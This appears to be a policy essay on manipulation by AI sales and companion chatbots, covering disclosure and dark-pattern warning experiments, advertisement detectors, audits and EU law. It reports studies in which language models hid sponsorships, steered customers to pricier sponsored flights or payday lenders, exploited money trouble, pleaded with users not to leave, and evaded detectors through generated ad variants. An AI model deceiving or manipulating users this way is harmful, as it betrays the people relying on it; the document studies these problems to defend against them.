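**Familiarity.** The system may know the user's tastes, history and politics, while the user knows nothing true about the character it plays. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence that a system can gain this kind of knowledge from ordinary conversation. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, and software then estimated their values from the conversations. The estimates agreed moderately well with a standard questionnaire, but overstated how much people valued self-direction and understated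 how much they valued tradition. Thirteen participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses apparent understanding to mislead people.

However, an AI that knows someone's values can't necessarily change their mind. In the political experiments, personal information barely increased persuasion. A human seller who has served the same family for 20 years also knows them well, but the family has come to know her over that time too.

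**Continuity.** A platform can keep a record of which tactics worked on a person while appearing to him as a different character each time. Car dealers also keep customer records, but the customer knows he has come back to the same showroom. OpenAI can already use people's past chats and their reactions to earlier advertisements to choose new ones, but none of the products described so far presents a single seller as different characters.

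The feelings an avatar displays are invented, since a company can give it any expression it likes. The claim that the system reads the user's feelings is weaker, because it still can't reliably judge interest from cameras and microphones. Human sellers also fake enthusiasm and read faces but, unlike an avatar, they may be given away by their own expressions.

Rosenberg expects AI agents to master sales tactics, psychology and negotiation more thoroughly than any person. His example is DeepNash, a DeepMind system that learned to bluff in the board game Stratego. The hidden-goal tests are more relevant, because most models used a customer's money trouble as a selling point without special training. But human sellers learn such tactics too, and nobody has shown that chatbots are persuasive because they know more of them.

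**Intelligence.** AI now matches or outperforms people on many reasoning tasks, as Rosenberg expected, but he cites no experiment linking this ability to sales. Some human sellers are also much cleverer than their customers, and people do not usually consider that unfair in itself.

**Authority.** Rosenberg fears that people will defer to assistants they believe are more intelligent than them. He bases this on general research about deference to experts. The participants who came to believe that AI understood their values did not necessarily think they should obey it. Human doctors and financial advisers have this kind of authority, but car sellers have little, because customers expect them to be biased.

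Authority may therefore matter less in a labelled sales chat than in a general assistant. Someone who asks the same assistant about his health, his taxes and his marriage may also trust what it says about cars. If a sponsor pays for that advice, the assistant is more like a financial adviser who takes secret commission than a salesperson. The salesperson objection doesn't apply, because the customer thinks the adviser is working for him.

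### Questions that separate the cases

Cohen believes that no definition can capture manipulation, because cases differ by degree in several features, such as how transparent the influence is and whether it exploits a weakness. Barnhill is more practical. She thinks that, for many purposes, people should identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem. Four questions can be used to apply her approach to an adaptive conversation.

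**Whose goal does the change serve?** The tutor's new example serves the pupil. A sale can serve both sides, so the seller's profit doesn't prove wrongdoing, but it is a reason to ask the other questions. When the companion pleads with a user who has just said goodbye, it serves a goal that the user has rejected.

**What does the change leave out?** If the chatbot drops the crash ratings, the buyer loses the information he came for, whereas he loses nothing he wanted if it drops the sound system. Which omissions matter depends on the buyer's stated purpose, so a seller who never asks what he wants can't claim to have served that purpose.

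It matters whether a response appeals to the user's judgement or to their emotions. Telling a car buyer a fact about the engine appeals to his judgement of the car, while reminding him that his colleagues may look down on him appeals to his shame. An appeal to emotion is not always a bad sign, since fear of a crash is a good reason to read the crash ratings. The test is whether the feeling fits the decision, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree about that.

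**Would the user accept the change if the chatbot explained it?** The explanation has to be specific. Very few people would be offended if a chatbot selling cars said, "I stopped talking about the sound system because you seemed bored." But most sales would end if it said, "I stopped mentioning the crash ratings because they were putting you off," or "I keep bringing up your colleagues because you seem ashamed of your car." A companion chatbot would have to say, "I told you I needed you because people stay longer when I say that."

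The explanation is useful even when nobody planned the influence. The honest dealer might find nothing suspicious in his chatbot's instructions, but he would recognise the problem if he read "I keep mentioning your brakes because worried customers write back." It also exposes the coffeehouse pitch, because explaining that pitch would require admitting first that the couple don't exist.

Acceptance is still an imperfect test. A lonely user might accept the companion's explanation because she is afraid of losing the companion, and her consent would then be further evidence of her vulnerability. People also react differently, so the woman who stayed sober might be grateful or furious when she discovered what her friends had done, even though the articles were true and the evening went as she had wanted.

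## Would disclosure or other safeguards be enough?

A chatbot can truthfully tell a car buyer that it is an AI without revealing that it is working for a sponsor and tracking the buyer's eyes. It could disclose five separate facts, and the buyer could use each one differently.

| Fact disclosed | What the buyer would hear | What he could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | "I'm an AI. I have never owned or driven this car." | Stop treating the praise as an owner's experience |
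| Who pays | "The company that makes this car is paying for our conversation." | Discount the praise and find an independent review |
| What the system senses | "Your glasses are sending me your gaze and the width of your pupils." | Switch off the sensors or take off the glasses |
| What the system is trying to achieve | "My instructions are to get you to book a test drive today, even if another car would suit you better." | Ask about rival cars, wait a day or leave |
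| That it has just changed course | "I moved on to the engine because you looked up when I mentioned it." | Ask to go back to safety |

Disclosing that the speaker is an AI would ruin the pitch in the coffeehouse, but someone using a chat window already knows. Telling users about the sensors helps only if they can switch them off, because people can't control how their pupils react.

The sentence about changing course would help most when the chatbot drops a topic he needs, but a chatbot that explained every change would be very annoying. The company could instead keep a list of changes that he can open when he likes. If a bandit algorithm made the changes, the company could use its counts to give an accurate reason for each one. A language model that adapts because of an instruction has no such record, so if he asks why it changed the subject, it may give a plausible reason that had nothing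 to do with the change.

### An AI label against a statement of purpose

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two of these disclosures. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for one side. It had instructions to persuade with facts and to hide that goal. One group received no disclosure. Another saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it, which is close to what European law now requires. The third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

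Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without any disclosure, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the instructions. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, so few had overlooked it. But almost 30% of those who saw no label also thought they remembered one, and at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr use research on persuasion knowledge, which is what people know about others' attempts to persuade them, to explain the difference. People resist more when they recognise such an attempt, so a disclosure has little effect if it only confirms what they had already guessed. Participants who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. The experiment can't show which part of the instructions had these effects. The order to conceal,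 which an honest seller's instructions would not contain, may have been the most alarming part.

Half the effect remained even with this disclosure. A buyer who learns that a chatbot is designed to sell him a car knows to be careful, but not which of its claims are wrong or what it has left out. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people recognised that an assistant was steering them but still often chose the product it promoted. Some may have wanted it anyway, or not cared enough to keep looking. Indifference could also help explain why the "Sponsored" label had no significant effect when Salvi and colleagues tested it on e-books. A notice may also surprise people less once they have seen it many times.

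### The case for requiring disclosure anyway

Disclosure can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change what people buy. Someone who knows that a conversation is a sales pitch can decline it or agree to hear one side. The British experiment could not measure this benefit, because participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation. Less persuasion isn't always better, since a warning may also lead people to reject true and useful information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments might want to use chatbots to inform the public, and that disclosure could make these less effective too.

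Disclosure can also improve competition. Participants who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A company that had to publish such instructions would therefore have a reason to change them. Buyers could choose an assistant that works for them over one that sellers pay for, but only if they can tell the two apart.

A regulator can prove that a statement is false more easily than it can prove manipulation. An investigator can check a claim that nobody sponsors a chatbot against the company's contracts, and can compare the chatbot's declared goal with its instructions. Because a company could misstate its purpose, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

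The company should build the disclosure into the screen or voice interface rather than rely on the chatbot to provide it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested language models as travel assistants whose operator had sponsorship deals with some airlines. When the models brought up a sponsored flight the customer had not asked for, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

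### A dog that barks at manipulation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a warning system that appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat. A separate AI model reads each exchange, and the dog barks when the model detects one of five dark patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand. In an experiment published in August 2026, the researchers assigned 150 Americans to five groups of 30 and had them plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot was scripted to use a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 replies, and participants had to make a choice after each of those 10.

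| Defence | Manipulative suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, which required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning had a statistically significant effect compared with no defence. Judging by the spread of the results, that effect could be anywhere from about 8 to 28 percentage points. The groups were too small to rule out an effect from the briefings or the compulsory reply. In one task, the chatbot praised a hotel that had worse ratings and a higher price than its neighbour. Half of the undefended group chose it, compared with 13% of those who received the dismissible warning.

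The warning changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the dismissible warning did not significantly increase flagging. People most often flagged replies in which the chatbot claimed human memories or feelings, yet they still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with such claims. The barking may have made people pause. It may also have made them more likely to reject any suggestion, but the figures cover only manipulative suggestions, so they don't show whether people also turned down good ones.

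For the average person with the dismissible warning, the dog missed about one of the 10 scripted dark patterns and barked about four times at replies that had none in the script. Nearly a third of its barks were therefore false alarms according to the script, although some may have been correct because the chatbot occasionally used a dark pattern unprompted. People might learn to ignore the dog over months of everyday use.

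It also has to read everything the user types. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a freely available model so that a future version could run on the user's device, but in the experiment the model ran on a server. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), a paper on detecting manipulation in conversations between people, warns that such tools could invade privacy and mistake healthy disagreement for manipulation. It recommends outside audits of the detectors.

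### Finding advertisements inside answers

Ordinary ad blockers rely on technical clues such as web addresses, which don't help when a chatbot writes the advertisement into its answer, so researchers train software to recognise the wording. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained seven detectors on answers that AI systems had written from search results, some with advertisements inserted. They then had newer language models write advertisements in different styles, from openly emotional to covert and factual. The best detector still found about 99% of the covert ones. A random forest, a simpler method that needs much less computing power, fell from 91% on familiar advertisements to 43% on the hardest new ones.

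The simulated advertisers in that test changed their style but had no detector to practise on. *TeamCMU at Touché* (Kim, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that had one. A language model wrote ten versions of each advertisement, and the software kept the version the detector rated least likely to be an advertisement. Chai used the same method, with a different score, to get more replies. The detection rate fell from 92% to 50%. For a related detector that played no part in choosing the versions, it fell from 87% to 54%, so keeping a detector secret would give only limited protection. In the research competition that Kim and colleagues entered, the best detector found 76% of advertisements, and about a fifth of its alarms were false.

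Even a perfect detector of this kind would flag a sentence praising the sponsor's car but miss the omission of the car's crash ratings.

### Asking for a neutral table

Customers can also give the chatbot their own instructions. Wu and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between a sponsored flight and an equivalent one that cost little more than half as much. The operator's instructions only encouraged the models to favour the sponsor, so they could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying. Even so, 18 of the 23 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

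*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in May 2026 on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers then added a short request (at most 30 tokens) to the customer's message. The table shows the share of replies that recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the customer added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
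|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The most successful request combined a table with an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Because the sponsored flight always cost more, that instruction came close to telling the model to reject it. The request to disregard sponsors is better evidence that a customer can override the operator, because it worked almost as well without mentioning price. But these operators had not told their models to resist such requests, as a determined seller might.

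A car buyer can't reduce his choice to one number. He could ask for a table of prices, crash ratings, boot space and running costs, which would make it harder for the chatbot to skip a topic because he finds it boring. The chatbot would still select the cars, and he would need to check the figures elsewhere.

This defence works only for people who know about it and can use it. In another test, the customer was in financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans. Both OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues tried their requests only on flights. They doubt that someone in such distress would shop around, and they see safety training as the only remaining protection. Some newer models may already behave better, as GPT-6.1-sol did in the hidden-goal tests.

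### Banning persuasive feedback loops

Rosenberg would put the burden on companies rather than their customers. In his 2023 paper, he called for a ban on "closing the loop" around users for persuasive purposes, and suggested barring platforms from tracking emotional reactions through the voice, face or body. In his CEPA article, he extended the proposed tracking ban to what users say.

A ban on using bodily signals would stop the glasses in the coffeehouse from steering the couple's conversation, but it would not affect ordinary sales chats. A ban that covered words would stop a seller's chatbot from dropping the sound system from its pitch after a customer typed that he never listens to music. It could also stop a health service's chatbot from responding to a smoker's own reasons for not quitting. A tutor that only explains would probably be allowed, but one that talks a bored pupil into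 another exercise might not be.

Rosenberg recognises that the loop has good uses. In an essay for Imagining the Digital Future, he says it allows a wearable device and its wearer to work as a single system. In his 2026 chapter on augmented reality, he writes that using AI agents to sell customers more "is not a societal threat" and worries more about propaganda, but the ban he proposes there would cover both sales and propaganda.

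It is uncertain how much persuasion a ban on loops would prevent. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that conversation connects observation and influence more closely than a social-media feed does, but presents this as a hypothesis. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, much of the persuasive power came from the amount of information, which the ban would not affect.

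The ban also would not stop the invented couple from reciting a fixed script, but other proposals in Rosenberg's 2026 chapter address that. Simulated salespeople would have to look different from real people, announce when they are promoting something and name the sponsor. Virtual products could glow or shimmer. He would also forbid avatars that copy features of the user's face or voice to win trust.

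An inspector could check compliance with a ban on bodily signals by finding out whether the sales software receives them. If it does, the inspector could replay the same conversation many times with different gaze readings and see whether the replies change systematically. No such test works for text, because the words that reveal a customer's interest are also the words the chatbot has to answer, so a regulator would have to judge the purpose of each adaptation.

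### Deleting the reactions

Rosenberg also wants to stop platforms from keeping records of users' behaviour. He accepts that augmented-reality glasses must track the wearer's location and actions, but sees no need to store that data. Without stored reactions, an AI seller could not learn over several months that a particular buyer gives in when it mentions his colleagues. It could still adapt within a single conversation, and a model already trained on many people's reactions would keep what it had learned.

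A strict rule would also make a tutor forget where a pupil got stuck last week. A narrower rule could let users save facts they have stated, such as needing room for three child seats, while requiring companies to delete reactions they have inferred. Inspectors could check compliance by examining a company's databases. They could also open two test accounts, respond warmly to flattery in one and to facts in the other, then send identical messages from both a week later and compare the replies.

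To find out whether a chatbot exploited a buyer's fears, an investigator needs a record of the conversation and of the signals the chatbot used. Regulators could require companies to keep these records for a limited time in a separate store that the sales system can't read.

### Changing what the system is rewarded for

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes an incentive to manipulate in systems trained on approval, clicks or viewing time. A different reward could remove that incentive, whereas deleting data does not change a system's objective.

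Suppose a car seller tests two approaches on 100 customers each. Playing on their worries sells 30 cars, but 12 of those buyers regret the purchase a month later. Explaining the car plainly sells 24, and three buyers regret it. A system rewarded for every sale will learn to play on people's worries, because that sells more cars. If it is rewarded only when the buyer has no regrets, it will learn to explain the car plainly, because that produces 21 such sales instead of 18.

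This would not block any particular tool, although it could penalise a seller whose customers regret a purchase for unrelated reasons, such as losing a job. The answers also arrive late, many buyers won't reply, and a seller could pester them for good ratings. A company might resist the change because, as in the example, it would sell six fewer cars.

Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest is not a sufficient safeguard. When Wu and colleagues did this, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often than before, in many cases more than 90% of the time. Maier and colleagues found that the same kind of instruction cut GPT-4o's rate only from 45% to 26%.

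If a company uses a reward model, an auditor could test it directly with pairs of replies that differ by one sentence, such as a plea not to leave. If the version with the plea regularly scores higher, the reward model gives the system an incentive to plead, whatever the company's policy is.

### Outside audits

Auditors should compare a chatbot's declared purpose with its instructions, its rewards and what it tells customers. If they check only one of these, they could miss the problem. In the honest dealer's case, the evidence would be in the logs.

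Audits need not prohibit any useful product, but they cost money, which could drive small sellers out of the market. Many small sellers would rent a chatbot from a large company, so it would make sense to audit that company first. Conversation logs contain customers' debts, illnesses and family troubles, so auditors could do much of their work with invented customers and ask for real conversations only when something looks wrong. They should use ordinary customer accounts so that the company can't prepare a version that behaves better for them.

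Measuring how a chatbot behaves is hard. Maier and colleagues used language models to judge the replies. At first, a limit on the length of the judge's output made the rate of sponsored recommendations appear to be 4.7%, when the original study suggested about 65%. In another early version, the judge's input included the tested model's private reasoning as well as its reply to the customer. The reasoning contained the word "sponsoring", so the judge marked the sponsorship as disclosed, and the concealment rate appeared to be 3% instead of roughly 96%.

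Even after they fixed these errors, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 47% to 71% for the same replies, depending on which model judged them. A company could therefore pass or fail an audit because of the auditor's choice of model. Auditors should keep every reply and publish their methods so others can check the result.

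## What does European law allow?

If the coffeehouse were in the European Union, the invented couple's pitch would already be illegal, mainly under a 2005 consumer law that does not mention AI. A chatbot that openly speaks for a car maker is allowed to do most of what a human seller can. A companion chatbot that begs an adult not to leave is probably legal today. Two proposals from the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, could change that, but neither is binding until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopt it.

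| Law | Status in December 2026 | Disguised car pitch | Companion that pleads with an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Applies | Illegal only if significant harm is likely | Illegal only if significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Applies | Must reveal the AI and any emotion recognition | Must reveal the AI |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Applies | Illegal | Probably legal |
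| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Applies | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Applies | Secret sensing is illegal | Legal with notice and a lawful basis |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Would stay illegal | Could become illegal, especially if it keeps pleading |
| KIDS Act | Proposed | No effect on an adult buyer | New limits if minors can use the service |

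### The threshold of significant harm

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 bans a short list of uses, and the bans discussed here have applied since 2 February 2025. The one on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has four conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques are meant to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
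3. The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The couple in the coffeehouse clearly meet the first condition, because the company made them look like real customers. They plausibly meet the second and third, since the man can't judge their praise properly if he thinks they own the car. The case therefore depends on the fourth condition, significant harm. If he buys a suitable car at a normal price, he has not suffered significant harm, however he came to buy it, but the ban may apply if the pitch leads him to take out a loan he can't repay.

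The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on these bans do not bind courts, but they tell authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the victims are. The AI Act's preamble says that common, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Article 5 mentions harm to groups, so a regulator might argue that small losses to thousands of buyers add up, though the company would reply that no buyer had lost much.

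Openness is no defence for a companion that says "Please don't leave, I need you!", because the preamble includes techniques that people notice but can't resist. Harm is again hard to show, since in the farewell experiment this plea kept people in the conversation only about 26 seconds longer than a neutral reply did. Under the preamble, harm can accumulate, so months of pleading might count. But a regulator would need evidence that the pleas had damaged someone's health or finances, for example, and the month-long chatbot trials did not test farewells separately.

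Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but only where significant harm is involved. According to the guidelines, serious debt can be such a situation but loneliness can't, because anyone may experience it. Exploiting a healthy adult's loneliness therefore falls outside this ban, though Article 5(1)(a) may still apply. A car seller using AI to exploit a customer's debts is at greater risk of breaching Article 5(1)(b) than one using it to exploit a fear of looking poor.

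In the hidden-goal tests, the chatbot steered an airline passenger who was very short of money towards a voucher worth $270 less than her refund. Losing $270 might be significant harm for someone who can't pay the rent, though most people would not call it that. The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### A camera for the shopper but not for the pupil

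Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The preamble cites doubts about the science and the imbalance of power between, for example, an employer and staff. The ban does not cover shops or coffeehouses.

Oddly, this means a school may not use a webcam tutor like Aura to detect whether pupils are bored, even if it helps them, but a car seller may use the same software on customers. The guidelines give a school inferring its pupils' interest and attention as an example of a banned use. Under the same guidelines, the Act bans a call centre from analysing its employees' voices for emotion, but not its customers' voices. The distinction makes sense if customers can refuse more easily than pupils or employees, but the man in the coffeehouse does not know about the analysis, so he cannot refuse it.

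Outside workplaces and schools, the AI Act classifies emotion recognition as "high-risk". Companies will have to manage the system's risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or the voice. Software that infers excitement from a smile and a change in pupil size meets this definition, but software that only records where someone is looking does not. Trying to detect from such data whether the man wants to buy would concern his intentions, even if a company argued that interest is not an emotion. These rules do not cover the text version of the car pitch, because three typed lines about acceleration are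 not biometric data.

### What the company has to tell the user

The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50(1), a company that provides an AI system must make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Under Article 50(3), a company that uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. The May agreement left both dates unchanged but gave makers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to generated content. Those marks would not help the man in the coffeehouse, because he sees only the couple.

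The company behind the glasses might argue that Article 50(1) does not apply because the couple talk to each other, not to him. That argument is weak because his reactions determine what they say next. If it succeeded, a separate duty to label deepfakes might still apply, but only if the couple count as resembling "existing persons", which is debatable because the software invented them.

Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, an ordinary chatbot only needs a notice that it is an AI. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the Act's requirements for chatbots and customer-service assistants as minimal. In the British experiment on disclosure, labelling the chatbot as an AI did not make it less persuasive.

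### Posing as a satisfied customer

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers businesses' conduct towards consumers, whatever technology they use. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls it a "safety net" for cases that narrower laws miss. The directive also applies to companies outside the EU that target consumers there, so the maker of the glasses could not avoid it by operating from California.

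An annex to the directive lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances. Point 22 includes "falsely representing oneself as a consumer", which is what the company does through the couple. Point 23c bans false consumer endorsements. A regulator would only have to prove the disguise, not that the man bought the car, lost money or even believed the couple.

A labelled sales chatbot does not break point 22, so its conduct has to be judged under the directive's more general rules:

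- It may stop talking about the sound system because the buyer is bored. He has not lost any information he needs.
- Leaving out mediocre crash ratings is riskier. Article 7 bans omitting material information that the average consumer needs in the circumstances, if this is likely to change a purchasing decision. A buyer who has asked for a safe car has a strong case, though the seller could say that the ratings are easy to find.
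- Returning repeatedly to a worry about looking poor is probably legal. Under Article 8, an aggressive practice must involve harassment, coercion or "undue influence", which requires a position of power over the consumer. The pressure must also significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, and a few remarks about his colleagues are unlikely to do that.

With the pleading companion, a regulator would first have to show that the plea affects a "transactional decision". The term is broad in the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, and staying in a conversation can count even if the user pays nothing. The regulator would then have to show that the plea significantly impairs an average adult's freedom to leave, which is difficult when the user can close the app.

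The annex does ban two similar practices. One is telling consumers that the seller's livelihood is at risk unless they buy, which resembles a companion saying it needs the user. The other is giving consumers the impression that they can't leave the premises until they sign a contract, which resembles a companion pretending to grab the user's arm. Neither ban applies directly, because the companion does not ask for a purchase or a signature. A regulator might have more success arguing that "I need you" is a false statement about the product, which could make it a misleading action under Article 6.

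### The gap in the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, whether or not they cause significant harm. But it applies only to online platforms, which store users' content and make it available to the public. A chatbot app that offers only private conversations does not make users' content public, although one that also lets users publish their own characters may be a platform in part.

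Even on a platform, the ban does not cover practices that already fall under the 2005 directive or data-protection law. If a character on Instagram pleaded with a user to stay so that Meta could show more advertisements, Meta could argue that this was a commercial practice covered by the directive. The regulator would then again have to consider the average consumer and their freedom to leave.

*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that Article 28 gives children somewhat better protection. Since 2024, platforms that minors can use have had to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, though the smallest companies are exempt. The Commission added more than 60 pages of guidelines in July 2025. Article 28, too, applies only to platforms, so it may not cover a separate companion app.

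### Pupils, pulse and data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when the glasses record the eye movements of someone the company can identify. The company needs a lawful basis, such as consent, and must tell him what it collects and why. The secret sensing in the coffeehouse is illegal because the company doesn't tell him it is measuring his reactions.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when a company uses it to identify someone. It applies if the glasses recognise the man by his iris, but generally not if they use the same eye to estimate his interest in engines. The AI Act's definition of biometric data has no such limit, so the same reading can count as biometric under the AI Act without triggering the GDPR's strictest rules. Pulse data may also have special protection because it can reveal something about his health.

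Other GDPR rights help less than they seem to. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and switching from loudspeakers to engines hardly has such an effect. Under Article 21, the man can stop a company from profiling him for direct marketing, but only if he knows it is happening.

Together, the laws in force require three of the five disclosures from the previous section. A company must say that the speaker is an AI, that a business is behind the message, and what personal data it collects. It doesn't have to publish a sales chatbot's instructions or tell customers when the chatbot changes the subject because they seem bored.

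### What the Digital Fairness Act would ban

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It would keep the existing list of banned practices, so the coffeehouse pitch would stay illegal. The Commission argues that the directive predates the "attention economy" and personalised selling. Neither Parliament nor the Council has taken a position yet.

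Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the wording follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but would apply to every business with an online interface. This would close the gap for companion apps. A regulator would not have to prove significant harm, as it must under the AI Act.

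It is less clear whether a chatbot's words are part of its interface. A company that instructs a chatbot to plead with users can reasonably be said to have designed the interface that way. If the chatbot learned to plead because users replied more often, the company could say it did not design that behaviour. But Article 10 also covers how a company operates an interface, and its test is based on likely effects, so a lack of intent might not protect the company.

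The proposal would also add ten deceptive designs to the annex of practices that are illegal in all circumstances. One is repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). A single plea to stay is not repeated, but a companion that pleads after every goodbye comes much closer to this practice. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal defines continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, which helps here. The Commission could add further deceptive designs without new legislation, including pleas after a goodbye.

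The proposal also contains rules on AI agents that act for consumers. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, describes these as shopping agents, which would include products like Meta's Muse. A car maker's chatbot acts for the seller, so the general ban in Article 10 is more relevant to it. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

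The Commission could investigate the most widespread violations itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. In November 2025, Goodwin estimated that the law could enter into force by late 2027, which would mean companies have to comply from late 2028.

### The worry about looking poor

Article 12 of the proposal would ban advertising based on profiling when the business knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or when it uses specially protected data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. If an advertiser learned from a chat that a man worries about looking poor, it could still use that worry to target him, because he is an adult and the worry isn't specially protected data.

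According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban, covering personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general, but Article 12 does not contain it. That ban would have been the rule closest to the exploitation in the car case.

The proposal changes the test for who counts as vulnerable. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the new test adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the digital-rights group EDRi, objects that "being vulnerable is no longer enough". She points out that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to a sales pitch.

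Article 13 would ban harmful personalised prices based on profiling if the seller knows that the buyer is vulnerable. But under the gravity requirement, the buyer's situation must be serious enough to impair his judgement. The buyer who needs another car by Monday because his has broken down probably wouldn't meet that requirement. He understands that he is paying too much, so a seller could take advantage of his situation without breaking this rule.

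Business groups object to the vulnerability rules for different reasons. CCIA, a technology industry association, warned in *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), published a month before the proposal, that companies might have to collect more sensitive data to find out who is vulnerable. This concern is reasonable for a shop that knows nothing about its customers, but it has less force for a chatbot that has already detected a customer's worry and is using it to sell him a car. Articles 12 and 13 also state that businesses don't have to process extra data to identify minors or vulnerable people.

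In APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), Elisa Rudolph, a lawyer for the German online retailers' association bevh, complains that the vague terms create legal uncertainty and that retailers would have to prove they did not know an advertisement's audience included vulnerable people. She has a point about vagueness, since a seller can't easily tell when a misfortune becomes grave enough. But a seller who wants to be safe can avoid using signs of distress to choose sales arguments.

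EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok argued during the consultation that existing law already covers these harms. It does cover the coffeehouse pitch, but it covers the companion chatbot much less well. Under the 2005 directive, a regulator would struggle to show that the chatbot's pleas significantly impair an adult's freedom to leave, and Article 25 of the Digital Services Act covers only platforms.

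### An off switch for pleading

Article 17 of the proposal deals with addictive design. The proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use that term in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies would have to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, if the companies intended that effect or could reasonably have foreseen it. These features include autoplay, streaks and certain AI interactions.

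A companion chatbot that pleads whenever its user says goodbye could fall under this rule. But the user would have to find the setting and choose to use it, and someone who feels guilty about leaving a chatbot may also feel guilty about silencing it. The Commission considered making companies switch off attention-maximising features by default. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She compares the likely result to cookie banners and worries that companies will use the off switch to defend designs that Article 10 should ban.

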